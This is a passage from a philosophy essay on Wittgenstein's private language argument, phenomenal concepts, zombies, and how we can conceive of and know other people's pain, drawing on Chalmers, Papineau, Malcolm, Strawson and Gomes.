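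William Child, an Oxford philosopher, makes a related distinction in an interview with Marshall in *wittgenstein and the limits of science*. Wittgenstein sometimes uses "inner" simply as a label for things such as sensations, thoughts and moods, and he never doubts that people have these. When he writes elsewhere that the "inner" is a delusion, the delusion he means is the picture of them as hidden behind behaviour in a separate realm.

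Wittgenstein is not a behaviourist in the usual sense. He says in §244 that "I am in pain" does not describe crying, and he thinks no difference could be greater than that between real pain and a good imitation of it. In §281 an objector asks whether he means that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. He answers that we can attribute sensations only to a living human being and to what behaves like one. This allows for a person to be in pain without showing it, as when a guest with a headache smiles all through dinner.

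A critic may still ask what makes real pain so different from imitation pain. Behaviourists and dualists both have answers; the behaviourist's is that someone who is pretending will stop when nobody is watching. Wittgenstein rejects both answers, and in §311 he also denies that I can show myself the difference by a private demonstration, since when I try, I may just be screwing up my face. His followers will say that the question needs no answer, because everyone already knows the difference between a child who is hurt and one who isn't. That is a fair reply if the critic only wants to know what "hurt" means, but it will not satisfy someone who suspects that everyone else might behave as they do without feeling anything.

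### Could red look different to you?

The beetles might differ without anyone finding out, and philosophers have long wondered whether the same is true of people's experiences of colour. Locke suggested in 1689 that a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's. The two men would use the same colour words for the same flowers, so nobody would know. Locke doubted that this happens.

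Wittgenstein takes up the idea in §272. If the essential thing about private experience is that nobody knows whether other people have *this* or something else, it would "thus be possible", although nobody could verify it, that some people have one sensation when they see red and others have a different one. The word "thus" is important because he is saying what follows from a certain conception of experience, which he has not accepted.

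In §273 Wittgenstein asks what "red" would then mean. It may mean something known to everyone, in which case each of us should have another word for his own sensation. Or it may *also* mean, for each person, something known only to him. Or perhaps the word only "refers to" the private thing. He replies in §274 that saying this does not help us understand what the word does. It merely expresses what it is like to do philosophy, as if I said "red" and cast a sidelong glance at my own sensation.

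Some philosophers say the idea of such hidden differences makes no sense, others that it makes sense but serves no purpose, and others that it concerns a fact we cannot learn.

Verificationists would say that the suggestion of hidden differences in colour makes no sense, because no experience could show that it was true. As we saw with the hairs on Caesar's head, this is a poor reason. Schroeder offers a better one in discussing the diarist's "S". We will never find out whether Queen Victoria remembered her wedding day just before she died, but we understand the suggestion because in many other cases we can tell whether someone is remembering something. But nobody could check the diarist's "S" under any circumstances. A follower of Wittgenstein could make the same argument about hidden differences in colour.

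But in some cases we could find out. Suppose a man wakes up and says in alarm that grass looks red and blood looks green. If he kept saying so and began to make mistakes at traffic lights, we would believe him. Wittgenstein discussed cases like this in his lecture notes of the 1930s.

There may even be people who have seen colours reversed since birth. Some people are colour-blind because their "red" receptors contain the pigment that belongs in the "green" ones, and others because their "green" receptors contain the "red" pigment. Martine Nida-Rümelin argued in 1996 that a small number of people probably inherit both conditions. Their pigments would be swapped, so they would sort colours normally, but ripe tomatoes might look to them the way grass looks to everyone else. This assumes that how a colour looks depends on which receptors respond and not on which pigment is in them, which scientists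 can investigate.

In §345, Wittgenstein warns against inferring that what sometimes happens might always happen, as when we reason that if colours can look different to some people, perhaps they look different to everyone. People sometimes disobey orders, but if nobody had ever obeyed one, the concept of an order would have lost its purpose. The comparison doesn't work well for colours, however, because if red looked different to each of us, drivers would still stop at red lights and "red" would have all the purposes it has now.

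That suggests that such differences don't affect the meaning of the public word, which was the point of the beetle example. But the differences may still exist, and what we see may still matter to us. Henry Hardy's Oxford thesis *Subjective Experience* (1976) defends what he calls the "simple-minded" model, in which each person is directly aware of his own experiences but at present has no way to compare them directly with anyone else's. On this view, hidden differences are facts that we cannot yet discover.

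We can therefore make sense of undetected differences that come with a difference in the eyes or the brain. In the disputed case, two people are alike in *every* physical respect, but colours still look different to them. No investigation could discover this. Vaaja points out that Wittgenstein would agree with David Chalmers that we describe such qualities only by referring to public things, such as grass and trees. But Wittgenstein would not accept that this leaves something we cannot communicate. Chalmers thinks it does, and that we can still think about it.

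### Concepts that come from having an experience

William Child (2015), in *Wittgenstein and phenomenal concepts*, describes phenomenal concepts as ways of thinking about an experience that only people who know what the experience is like can grasp. The usual argument for them is Frank Jackson's 1982 story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees a tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red.

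Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, asks which concept Mary needs in order to learn this. He distinguishes four ways of thinking about the quality of her new experience:

- as the quality that red things typically cause in people in her community;
- as the quality that red things typically cause in *her*;
- as "this quality", whatever it is that she is attending to now;
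- as the particular quality that it is.

Mary could use the first two kinds of concept in her room. The third is like pointing at something and calling it "that". But when she thinks that red things cause experiences of *such-and-such* a quality, she makes a discovery, and Chalmers argues that this requires the fourth kind, which he calls a pure phenomenal concept. Similarly, someone who had never felt pain might know that injuries cause it and that people hate it, but learn what it feels like only when a drug allowed her to feel it.

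Chalmers adds a twin, Inverted Mary, who is physically just like Mary but sees green where Mary sees red. When they leave their rooms, they say the same words but form different beliefs, because each belief gets part of its content from the experience itself. If this is right, it answers §273, because "red" can have a shared meaning while each person also has a concept of the quality he finds in his own experience.

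Chalmers accepts that a word for a pure phenomenal concept would in a sense be "private", since only one person could use it with full competence. He says this is just the sort of view Wittgenstein was attacking, but replies that he has seen no version of the private language argument that makes a strong case against it. He thinks some versions are too strict because they require a person to be able to apply a concept again later and recognise that he has applied it correctly. Someone could form a concept a moment before dying and never apply it again. On his view, it is enough that the concept applies to some actual and imaginary cases and not to others.

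This is a good reply if the diarist's difficulty is that he can't check his entries, but it is less convincing if he never settled what "S" applies to. Chalmers accepts that attention alone does not settle this. Two people can look at the same patch and form different concepts, one of an exact shade and the other of a broader range of reds. He attributes the difference to the "cognitive background" of their acts of attention, but leaves open what that consists of. A follower of Wittgenstein will want to know what in the diarist's mind makes "S" apply to throbs rather than to feelings in the knee.

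### Does nature sort our sensations?

Perhaps sensations fall into natural kinds that the diarist can use to give a sign meaning. Gold was a distinct kind of stuff before anyone had a word for it, and Child, in *Sensations, Natural Properties, and the Private Language Argument*, argues that the diary example works only if nothing similar is true of sensations. Wittgenstein thought that whether two things are of the same kind depends on how we classify them. If it depends instead on the sensations themselves, the diarist can use the sign to mean "the same kind of sensation as this one", and there will be a right and a wrong way to apply it later.

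Child points out that this is not quite enough. A single sensation may be a gnawing toothache, a pain and a bodily sensation, and nature does not determine which of these the diarist is naming. Christopher Peacocke, who defends inner reference, answers that what the word names depends on how the person is inclined to use it. If he applies it to all his pains and not only to toothaches, it means pain.

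Inclinations can also override natural classifications. Wittgenstein imagined a tribe that has two words where we have only "pain", one for pains with visible damage, which they pity, and another for pains such as stomach ache, which they mock. It would be silly to say that they are misusing a word for pain in general. Child concludes that classification depends partly on nature and partly on us.

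This gives the diarist a better defence. Inclination alone left no room for mistakes, but if his inclinations pick out one of a few natural kinds, he can be wrong about whether a particular sensation belongs to it. A follower of Wittgenstein can reply that other people can usually investigate natural kinds too. If the kind is a type of brain state, other people could understand "S" as well.

### Papineau's Marianna

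David Papineau accepts something close to that reply but still thinks Wittgenstein was wrong. He is a physicalist, meaning he believes conscious experiences are physical states of the body. But in an essay on theories of consciousness, he calls himself "a sort of dualist" about our *concepts* of them. He thinks we can refer to the same state either as a brain scientist would or by how it feels.

*Phenomenal Concepts and the Private Language Argument* (Papineau, 2011) argues that phenomenal concepts conflict with Wittgenstein's argument. *What We Can Learn about Phenomenal Concepts from Wittgenstein’s Private Language* (de Sá Pereira, 2016) describes Papineau's example of Marianna, who leaves a black-and-white room for a hall with patches of colour on the walls. She doesn't know which colour is which. She looks at a blue patch, attends to her experience and calls it "senso". Papineau observes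 that this looks just like the naming ceremony of Wittgenstein's diarist. But Marianna seems to have given her word a meaning, and she can later discover that blue things cause senso.

Papineau thinks "senso" is private only in the superficial sense that nobody else understands it, so he is not defending a language that must stay private for ever. He claims that the word has its meaning before anyone connects it with anything public. He had earlier suggested that the brain keeps a "template" of the first experience and compares later ones with it. According to Prinz and Pris, he concludes that Wittgenstein's argument is at fault, not phenomenal concepts. They disagree, and hold that the argument and the concepts conflict only if we misunderstand one of them or interpret it too narrowly.

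De Sá Pereira's reply to Papineau starts from §275, where Wittgenstein tells us to look at the sky and say how blue it is. If we point at anything, we point at the sky, not into ourselves. Philosophers call this the transparency of experience. When we try to attend to the experience, we find only what it is an experience *of*. De Sá Pereira concludes that Marianna has nothing inside her to name, and that she can know what kind of experience she is having only after learning that blue is the colour that usually causes it.

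This is plausible for colours but harder to accept for pain. When the child attends to the pain in her knee, she does not seem to be attending only to the graze. Wittgenstein suggests in §312 that the difference between pain and colour may be smaller than it appears. If certain patches on leaves hurt everyone who touched them, we might talk about "pain-patches" as we now talk about red ones. But people who talked this way could still want a word for what they feel when they touch the leaves.

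In the interview with Marshall, Child offers a compromise. A woman who has never had an electric shock receives several without knowing what they are, and learns to call the resulting feelings "φ sensations". Later she discovers that they are the tingling sensations she has read about. She now has two concepts of the same feeling, and she could not have had the first without feeling it. Child thinks Wittgenstein could accept this, because what makes these feelings *tingling* is their usual connection with things like electric shocks. If her use of "φ" did not generally correlate with the shocks, "φ" would not express a concept of tingling.

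I find this the most attractive way of reconciling the two sides, but it does not give Chalmers what he wants. On Child's account, the felt quality cannot vary independently of everything public. Chalmers, by contrast, has to explain how a concept a person forms only from his own case comes to pick out the same thing as the public word "pain". *Rosenthal's Challenge to Phenomenal Concepts*, a blog post about an objection by the philosopher David Rosenthal, raises this question and notes that Chalmers allows the concept and the word to pick out different things.

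Yousofipour (2026) asks how far the meaning of our phenomenal concepts depends on the people around us. In the 1970s Tyler Burge argued that a patient who thinks he has "arthritis" in his thigh has a false belief about arthritis, because other people's use determines what the word means. Yousofipour accepts that this holds for concepts we define by what typically causes an experience, and for those we keep after the experience is over. But he thinks it fails for pure phenomenal concepts, which are partly made up of the experience itself. He gives no independent reason to believe that such concepts exist.

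### Zombies

Chalmers's zombies are stranger than the ones in the demon's world because they are physically identical to us. He claims only that the idea of them contains no hidden contradiction, unlike the idea of a married bachelor, and he does not believe that any exist.

Goff, in *Real Acquaintance and Physicalism*, recalls that physicalists used to deny that we can even conceive of zombies. They thought that "pain" just means whatever state makes us cry out, avoid injury and so on. On this view, a zombie without pain is a contradiction, because zombies have such a state. Many physicalists now say that we can conceive of zombies but that they could not exist, just as we can conceive of water without hydrogen although water is H₂O.

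Wittgenstein considers a similar idea in §420, where he asks whether we can imagine that the people around us are automata. He thinks we perhaps can when we are alone in a room. But if we are among other people and say, for example, that some children's liveliness is mere automatism, he thinks the words will either become meaningless or give us an uncanny feeling. The man by the playground would certainly find it hard to sustain this thought, but that may only show how strongly he believes that the children are conscious.

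A better reply starts from the fact that the man's zombie twin uses the word "pain" correctly by every public test. He says "My knee hurts", limps to the doctor and denies that he is a zombie. A follower of Wittgenstein will say that we then have no reason to think he is saying something false, and that we have imagined an ordinary man and added the words "but he feels nothing". In §349 Wittgenstein says that when a supposition loses its ordinary application, we become aware of "the nakedness of the words and the picture".

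Chalmers can answer that he knows exactly what the words mean, because he can think about the feeling independently of how anyone behaves. But this answer relies on a pure phenomenal concept. He says that his discussion assumes we cannot reduce such concepts to physical or functional ones, and that anyone who finds his zombies inconceivable rejects this assumption. Whether people find zombies conceivable will probably depend on whether they accept pure phenomenal concepts, so zombies do not provide a separate argument for inner reference.

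### Dennett and the coffee tasters

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett went further than Wittgenstein by denying the existence of "qualia", the philosophical term for the felt qualities of experience. De Sá Pereira explains that he did so because some philosophers define qualia as things we cannot be mistaken about. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), Dennett also objected to the ideas that they are private, intrinsic and impossible to put into words. He denied that anything in people has all these features, but not that people are conscious or that they suffer.

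One of his examples concerns two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, who no longer enjoy the coffee they have worked with for years. Chase says the coffee tastes the same as ever but his standards have changed. Sanborn says his standards are the same but the coffee now tastes different to him. Either may be wrong, since a gradual change in his taste, memory or standards could lead him to say what he does. Neither can find out just by taking another sip and attending to the flavour. If we know our qualia infallibly, it is strange that the tasters cannot tell whether theirs have changed.

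The example resembles the beetle that keeps changing in its box, but Dennett draws a stronger conclusion than Wittgenstein did. Wittgenstein said that a sensation is not a nothing, and he wanted us to give up a misleading picture of it. Dennett offers a theory of what sensations are. He holds that tastes and pains consist entirely of many abilities and reactions that scientists can study.

The case of the coffee tasters Chase and Sanborn refutes the view that we are never wrong about our experiences, but it doesn't refute Chalmers. He thinks that people can be wrong even when they say "I am in pain". He considers a belief infallible only when someone forms a concept by attending to a quality and applies it to that very quality at that moment, whereas Chase and Sanborn have to compare today's taste with one from years ago. There can also be a fact about whether a taste has changed even if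 we don't know it.

### The gap that remains

If "pain" in the public language means, roughly, the state that injuries usually cause and that makes people cry, the child's grazed knee and tears may be all the man needs to know that she is in pain. But if he also has a pure phenomenal concept, he can ask whether what she has feels like *this*, or like anything. Papineau accepts that, however fully we describe a creature in physical terms, it always makes sense to ask whether it is conscious. So even if everyone agrees about how to use the word, there can still be an epistemic gap about how the pain feels, and the problem would have moved there rather than been dissolved.

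A physicalist like Papineau thinks the gap concerns only what we know. If pain is a certain brain state and the child is in that state, she is in pain, and no further fact is needed. But to learn which brain state it is, scientists have to rely on what people say they feel, and the sceptic doubts that other people feel anything.

Child's version of phenomenal concepts leaves less room for this doubt, because it ties the feeling to its usual causes and expressions. The arguments so far do not show whether Child or Chalmers is right. But even if Chalmers is right that the man can form a concept of pain just by attending to his own, the man must also be able to apply it to a pain he does not feel.

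## Can I conceive of a pain that is not mine?

A man with a pain in his hand can easily imagine having it in his arm, since only the place changes. In §302 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein points out that imagining someone else's pain is different, because it means imagining a pain one does not feel on the model of a pain one does feel. If the man by the playground imagines the pain in his own knee moving to the child's knee, he has only imagined himself feeling pain in the child's knee.

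In the *Blue Book* (online at the Wittgenstein Project), Wittgenstein says that I could conceivably feel pain in a tooth in another man's mouth. I would then be the one with toothache, and he might feel fine. So a toothache, unlike a gold tooth, need not belong to the man whose mouth it is in, though we are inclined to think it must.

So the place of a pain does not settle whose pain it is. At the end of §302 Wittgenstein says that people's behaviour may show where a pain is, but the one who has it is "the person who gives it expression". When the child holds her knee, she shows where it hurts, but the child is in pain, not the knee. Wittgenstein observes in §286 that if someone has a pain in his hand, we comfort the sufferer rather than the hand, and look into his face. To think of a pain that is not his own, the man has to think of somebody else who has it. It is not obvious where he could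 get this idea if every pain he has ever come across was his.

### Five o'clock on the sun

The man's knowledge of his own pain is not enough to explain what it means to suppose that the child is in pain. He might say he is supposing that she has the same thing he has so often had, but in §350 Wittgenstein compares this to explaining "It is five o'clock on the sun" by saying that it is the same time there as it is here when it is five o'clock. We know how to compare times in London and Sydney because the time of day depends on where the sun is in the sky. Nobody has told us how to compare times on the sun itself, and saying that the times are "the same" does not explain how.

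He then applies the comparison to a stove. If the stove and I are both in pain, then we can say that it has the same thing I have. But this doesn't help someone who can't make sense of a stove in pain. In §351 Wittgenstein allows that the words may bring images to mind, just as "five o'clock on the sun" may make us picture a grandfather clock showing five. He thinks "above" and "below" are an even better example. I can see that I am on top of the earth, so the people on the other side must be underneath. I know what "underneath" means, but it takes some reflection to notice that they could say the same about me.

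Insisting that the child either has this experience or does not, whatever anyone knows about it, does not explain what it means to say she has it. "Either she is in pain or she isn't" is true if "She is in pain" makes sense, so it cannot give that sentence its sense. In §352 Wittgenstein compares this to insisting that the digits 7777 either occur in the decimal expansion of π or do not. (Computers have since found them.) He thinks such remarks only give us a picture, in this case of a long row of digits that God can see and we cannot.

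Wittgenstein is objecting only to one explanation of what "She is in pain" means. The sentence itself is not as odd as "It is five o'clock on the sun", since people say it every day and know what to do when they hear it.

Explanations of this kind sometimes work. If an astronomer says that there is gold on a distant planet, she can explain that the planet contains the same stuff as her ring. We understand her even if nobody will ever go there, because we already understand how a metal can be in two places. A philosopher who thinks that pain is a type of brain state can explain the child's pain in the same way. But someone who knows pain only as something he feels has yet to explain what it would be for pain to exist where he does not feel it.

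### Malcolm against the argument from analogy

Wittgenstein had expressed the same worry in the *Blue Book*. As Vaaja (2014), in *Meeting Other Minds*, quotes him, he asks how I could "even have come by the idea of another's experience" if I could have no evidence for it. Norman Malcolm developed the worry into an argument in his 1954 review of the *Investigations*:

1. Suppose that I learn what pain is only from my own pains.
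2. No pain of mine could exist without my feeling it.
3. So part of what I learn is that a pain is something *I* feel.
4. So for me, "a pain that she feels and I do not" is a contradiction.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Malcolm distinguished this "external" attack on private language from an "internal" one. The internal attack is that the diarist's sign has no meaning even for him. The external attack is that even if he has a word for his own pains, he could not apply it to anyone else's. He would then be an unusual solipsist, unable even to think about other minds, whereas most solipsists believe only that they can't know about them.

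In 1958 Malcolm used this against Mill. According to *Augustine on Reasoning from One's Own Case* (Matthews, 1998), Malcolm held that the argument from analogy rests on the mistaken belief that each of us learns what thoughts and sensations are by having them. (Matthews adds that the argument already appears in Augustine, though not in Descartes, to whom many people have attributed it.) Mill starts from what the man has found in his own case. If Malcolm is right, someone who knew of pain only in this way could not understand the conclusion that the child is in pain, however strong the analogy was.

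Malcolm also posed a dilemma for Mill. If the man can tell from the child's behaviour that she is in pain, he doesn't need the analogy. If he can't, he doesn't know what the conclusion means. But the second half relies on something close to the verificationism that Thomson found in Malcolm's version of the private language argument.

The numbered argument does not obviously rely on verificationism, but its third step is doubtful. A girl who has seen hedgehogs only in her own garden does not conclude that a hedgehog has to be in her garden. Malcolm could answer that a hedgehog might live elsewhere, whereas the pain in my knee could not exist without my feeling it. But my sneezes could not exist without me either, and I can still think of yours. I ought to learn from my own pains that every pain needs someone to feel it, not that I must be the one who feels it.

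So Malcolm has shown that I need the idea of *someone*, of whom I am only one example, but not that another person's pain would be a contradiction. I can easily get this idea from sneezes, because I can see other people sneeze. It is much harder to see how I could get it from pains if I knew only how they felt. For Colin McGinn (not the Marie McGinn who wrote about the diary), the difficulty is that if I learn what pain is by introspection, my concept has a first-person element that I seem unable to remove. This element is no obstacle when I imagine a pain in my arm instead of my hand, but it is one when I try to think of your pain.

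Gareth Evans, an Oxford philosopher, gave a reason in 1982 why the man cannot keep his concept for his own pains and give up thinking about anyone else's. Evans held that thinking "Tom is angry" takes two abilities. One is the ability to think of Tom, which also lets a person think that Tom is tired or hungry. The other is an understanding of what it is to be angry, which also lets the person think that Anna is angry. Evans called this the generality constraint. If the man had no idea what it would be for the child to be in pain, he would not really have the thought "I am in pain" either, though the constraint does not explain how anyone comes to meet it.

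### Kripke and the missing owner

In the postscript on other minds in his 1982 book, Saul Kripke reads §302 differently from Malcolm. He starts from David Hume, who reported that when he looked into himself he found only particular perceptions, such as heat or pain, and never a self that had them. The eighteenth-century writer Georg Lichtenberg similarly suggested that we should say "there is thinking", as we say "there is lightning". If they are right, the man finds pain but no owner when he is in pain, so he has no model from which to imagine a different owner. The trouble for Kripke is therefore that the man never finds anything for "mine" to refer to, whereas for Malcolm it was that "mine" is part of what the man learns.

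Kripke's solution resembles his solution for "plus". He describes when we say that others are in pain and what part this plays in our lives, rather than looking for a fact about the child that the man could picture to himself. For example, we comfort the child and fetch a plaster. On this account, our pity and similar reactions make our attitude one towards someone in pain. We do not first conclude that she is in pain and then pity her as a result. Wittgenstein says something like this in §287, where he calls pity "a form of conviction that someone else is in pain".

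Kripke offered his book as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*), and we should read its postscript the same way. The postscript explains well why moving a pain to another body does not give it another owner. It fits less well with the end of §302, where Wittgenstein identifies the pain's owner as the person who expresses it. Wittgenstein may have thought that Hume looked for the self in the wrong place.

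Pity also raises a difficulty, because a bully may know that the child is in pain and enjoy it. Kripke can count enjoyment among the relevant reactions, but then it is hard to say what pity and cruel enjoyment have in common, except that both are reactions to the child's pain.

### Strawson on persons

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson had already given an account of the owner in his book *Individuals* (1959). He asks why we ascribe experiences to anything at all, and why to the very thing that also has a height and a weight. Strawson accepts that each person's experiences depend on one particular body, but he argues that this is only a contingent fact. In an example noted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), he imagines someone whose sight depends on three bodies. This person sees only when the first has its eyes open, from where the second is standing, and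 in the direction the third is facing. So the special role of one body gives a person good reason to care about it, but does not explain why he thinks of his experiences as belonging to a self.

Some philosophers conclude that experiences have no owner. On this "no-ownership" view, which Strawson thought Wittgenstein might once have held, experiences merely depend on a body, and the self is an illusion. Strawson objects that defenders of the view have to say that all *my* experiences depend on this body, and so rely on the notion of ownership they want to eliminate. According to the MIT handout, they could say "all *these* experiences" instead.

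Strawson's own view rests on an argument that he summarised in three sentences, which Latta, in *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, quotes. With its conclusion added, it goes roughly as follows:

1. I can ascribe experiences to myself only if I can ascribe them to others.
2. I can ascribe them to others only if I can identify other subjects of experience.
3. I cannot identify other subjects if they are *only* subjects of experience, like the souls Descartes believed in.
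4. So the subjects to which we ascribe experiences are not just souls.

The third step is easiest to understand if we suppose the man tries to think about the soul attached to the child's body. Nothing would settle whether it is the same soul as yesterday, or whether there is one soul or a hundred. Strawson concludes that the basic idea is that of a person, a single thing that can both weigh four stone and be in pain. He calls this idea primitive because we do not build it out of the ideas of a body and a mind. We can still imagine surviving our death without a body, but Ayer (1963) reports in *The Concept of a Person* that Strawson saw two drawbacks in this. Such a survivor would have no way of knowing about any others, and could keep a sense of who he was only by remembering his life as an embodied person.

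Ayer saw that Strawson's view blocks the argument from analogy in a new way. Earlier critics had said that Mill's evidence was too weak, but Strawson denies that the argument can start. A person cannot first learn about his own pains and then wonder whether other people have any, because he cannot think of a pain as his own until he knows how to ascribe pains to others.

This depends on how we understand the first premise. Strawson says in a footnote that his main point is "a purely logical one", and the MIT handout concludes that the premise is much weaker than it sounds. Anyone who can think that a tomato is red must be prepared to think that other things are red. If this is all Strawson means, the premise is the generality constraint, which is hard to deny. But then the second premise is doubtful, because someone can understand what it would be for others to be in pain without being able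 to pick any of them out. If he means that I must have a way of telling when others are in pain, the argument is stronger, but the first premise is no longer a purely logical point. Snowdon, in *'Persons' and Persons*, also finds some of Strawson's main arguments dubious but thinks he describes accurately how we think about ourselves, which seems a fair verdict.

### What the older arguments assume

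Gomes thinks that arguments of this kind have gone out of fashion because they assume a link between what a word means and how we find out whether it applies. One such argument asks how "pain" can mean the same thing in my case and in other people's when I know about my own pains and theirs in different ways. But I can tell whether my own arm is raised without looking, while I have to look to find out whether someone else's is, and "raised" means the same thing in both cases. The difference in how I know would matter only if the meaning of a word consisted in how we find out whether it applies.

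A more elaborate argument uses Bernard Williams's contrast between "I am in pain" and "There is pain". The second, like "It is raining", mentions nobody. When a child is hurt and a man is not, there is pain, but as far as the man's own experience goes, there is no pain. Both claims can be true only if the pain is over there and not here, so he has to think of pains as having a place. Strawson's followers add that the place has to be a person with a body.

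Strawson would say that it couldn't be a soul, because we cannot identify souls. Gomes replies that if identifying people means telling them apart by perception, the requirement is too strong. He can think, for example, that the well-camouflaged ninjas in his garden must be very patient, although he cannot see any of them. If identifying someone only means singling them out in thought, the man can single out the soul connected with the child's body. Strawson has an answer in his later book on Kant, where he holds that a concept has no meaningful use unless we can say what experience would lead us to apply it. Gomes observes that this is a form of verificationism, and that the argument fails without it.

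### A pain in my own knee

Gomes's own version concerns how we experience sensations, not what we must believe about them. If sensations were entirely separate from the body and its behaviour, a person would experience a pain as a mere change in his consciousness, which he could report by saying "There is pain". Nothing in this experience would distinguish the pain's existing from his feeling it, so the experience could not teach him what it would be for a pain to exist without being his.

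The man might try to avoid this problem by thinking of the child's pain as the feeling that causes her to cry. Gomes replies that this is circular. To understand that one thing causes another, the man has to understand what both are, and he is still trying to work out what it would be for her to have the feeling.

Gomes's solution, which he calls the embodiment response, is that we experience our pains as more than changes in consciousness. As the philosopher Bill Brewer points out, we feel a pain in a particular part of the body, such as a knee or a tooth. Gomes concludes that I feel my pains as states of a person who takes up space and moves about. Other people also take up space and move about, so I can understand what it would be for one of them to be in pain.

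Beliefs and intentions are harder to explain this way, because we don't feel them in a part of the body. Gomes suggests that once we can think of other people as having sensations, we may be able to extend the idea to the rest of their mental lives. Or, he suggests, we might also experience our thoughts as belonging to an embodied person. He quotes the psychiatrist Frank Fish, who wrote that our thoughts ordinarily have a quality of "my-ness".

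Section 302 raises a more serious problem for Gomes. Brewer's observation is about where a pain seems to be, but Wittgenstein pointed out that I could feel a pain in someone else's body and it would still be mine. So feeling a pain in a location is not enough to give me the idea of another person's pain. Gomes needs the stronger claim that I feel the pain as a state *of* a person. This is plausible for someone who limps, rubs his knee and sees other people do the same. But then he may get his idea of a person from living among other people, as Strawson thought, and not just from how his knee feels.

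### Innate concepts and theories

Gomes's problem arises only if we get the concept of pain from our own pains, and some philosophers deny that we do. One alternative is that the concept is innate. This would explain how a child has it without learning it from her own case, but not what she understands when she thinks of someone else's pain. Similarly, the drug that teaches an adult English overnight would explain how he came to know the language, but not what he understands by its words.

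Another alternative is that children pick up a theory of how people work, usually without noticing. According to this theory, pain is the inner state that injuries cause and that makes people cry out and protect the hurt place. The man can apply this idea to the child exactly as he applies it to himself, and his own case has no special role. This account fits well with inference to the best explanation, and with the fact that people with congenital insensitivity to pain use the word competently.

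Gomes objects that the theory leaves out the painfulness of pain, much as Melnyk had earlier objected to Pargetter. Someone could know the whole theory without knowing that pain hurts, or what hurting is like. A defender can add that pain is an unpleasant state, but we may then ask how he understands "unpleasant". So the theory solves the conceptual problem only for an idea of pain that includes less than the one most of us think we have.

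Thomas Nagel thought the interesting question was how I can think of my own mind, which I know from the inside, as just one example of something that other people also have. In *Three Problems of Other Minds*, Engelland (2019) gives two reasons why this question can seem more interesting than how we know that other people have minds. It does not depend on Descartes's artificial doubts, and it seems to need its own solution, whereas Bertrand Russell could defend our knowledge of other minds with a general principle of scientific inference.

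Anita Avramides proposes that we can have a concept of mind so abstract that it doesn't refer to any point of view. I would then not need to get from my point of view to yours. Engelland objects that this leaves out what we wanted to explain, because thinking of another person's mind means thinking of another point of view on the world. He thinks a more promising start is how we are aware of other people as they move about and look at things, including at us. This is close to Gomes's view, although Engelland puts more weight on our experience of others and Gomes on our experience of ourselves.

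### Does the concept bring knowledge with it?

Malcolm thought that solving the conceptual problem would also solve the epistemological one. As the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry summarises his view, we can ask how we know about other minds only if we can think about them, and whatever explains how we think about them also explains how we know about them. On this view, the sceptic's radical doubt undermines itself, because he needs the concept of pain to state the doubt and could not have that concept if the doubt were justified.

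The obvious objection is that having a concept does not show that anything falls under it. We know what a unicorn would be, though there are none. The sceptic thinks that exactly one thing, himself, falls under the concept of a being in pain, and Ayer argues that this is consistent. A general concept does not limit how many things it applies to, so the sceptic must admit that others *could* be in pain, but not that any of them are or that he could ever know it.

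Ayer considers the reply that Strawson meant something stronger, perhaps that I do not have the concept unless I treat certain observations as establishing that other people are in pain. But suppose lifelike robots have brought up a girl. They cry out when they fall and comfort her when she does, and she learns from them to say "It hurts". She says that they are in pain just when we would say it of each other. If they feel nothing, she is wrong every time she says this of them, though she is right about her own pain. One might object that the robots' builders must have felt pain, or there would have been no such word for her to learn. Even so, she could not know this by understanding the word.

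In 1968 the Canadian philosopher Barry Stroud made a more general objection, aimed at transcendental arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transcendental Arguments* describes these as starting from some obvious fact about our mental life and claiming that something else is necessary for it. Strawson, for example, starts from the fact that we ascribe experiences to ourselves. Stroud objected that such an argument shows at most what we have to *believe*. Perhaps nobody could think about his own pains unless he believed that other people sometimes had pains too, but the belief could play this role in his thinking even if it were false.

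The lecture notes *Part II Metaphysics* illustrate this with an argument of Kant's. We experience events as happening in a definite order, and perhaps we could not do so unless some of them *seemed* to cause others. It does not follow that any of them really do. According to *Stroud's Proposal for Removing the Threat of Skepticism*, Stroud thought that such arguments typically need an implausible verification principle to defeat the sceptic, and he mainly had in mind Strawson and the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker. If a claim has meaning only when we can find out whether it is true, then the sceptic's question is meaningful only if we can answer it. But anyone who accepts this principle can use it directly against the sceptic, without Strawson's argument.

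Strawson can accept Stroud's objection and still argue that, if we cannot think about ourselves without believing in other people's pains, a sceptic cannot give up this belief. He later put more weight on this argument than on refuting the sceptic. But a belief we cannot avoid may still be false, so the argument does not tell the man how he knows that other people have pains.

Malcolm's followers can reply that Stroud's objection assumes that beliefs about other minds go beyond anything we observe. As the current Stanford entry explains, one solution to the conceptual problem may remove this assumption. Suppose that we can think about pain only as a state that persons express in what they do. Then when the man describes the child as crying because she hurt herself, he is already describing her as in pain, without first seeing only a moving body and wondering whether it has a mind.

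Critics suspect that this view is behaviourism again. The reply is that the view does not reduce pain to movements, since it describes the behaviour itself in terms of what the behaviour expresses. Critics of the argument from analogy had often attacked its notion of a mind as obscure, but Long (1964), in *The Philosophical Concept of a Human Body*, thought its notion of a body also raised difficulties. McDowell similarly believes that philosophers have invented the idea of a mere human body and should return to the idea of a human being. Crispin Wright doubts that only philosophers have this idea, and surgeons and undertakers presumably use something like it.

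Gomes is also wary of moving so quickly from concepts to knowledge. I may feel my own pains as states of an embodied person and still be unsure how much of another person's pain I can perceive. But he thinks the conceptual problem changes how we should approach the problem of knowledge. On the argument from best explanation, a pain is a small hidden item that may or may not be behind the crying, so it can hardly be anything but a hypothesis. If we start instead with the child, who falls, looks round for her mother and begins to cry, it is less clear that her pain is hidden at all.

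But she could do all this while pretending. If the meaning of "pain" connects crying with pain, the connection must be loose enough to allow for pretence but strong enough for the man to know that she is in pain.

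## Is behaviour a criterion of pain or only evidence for it?

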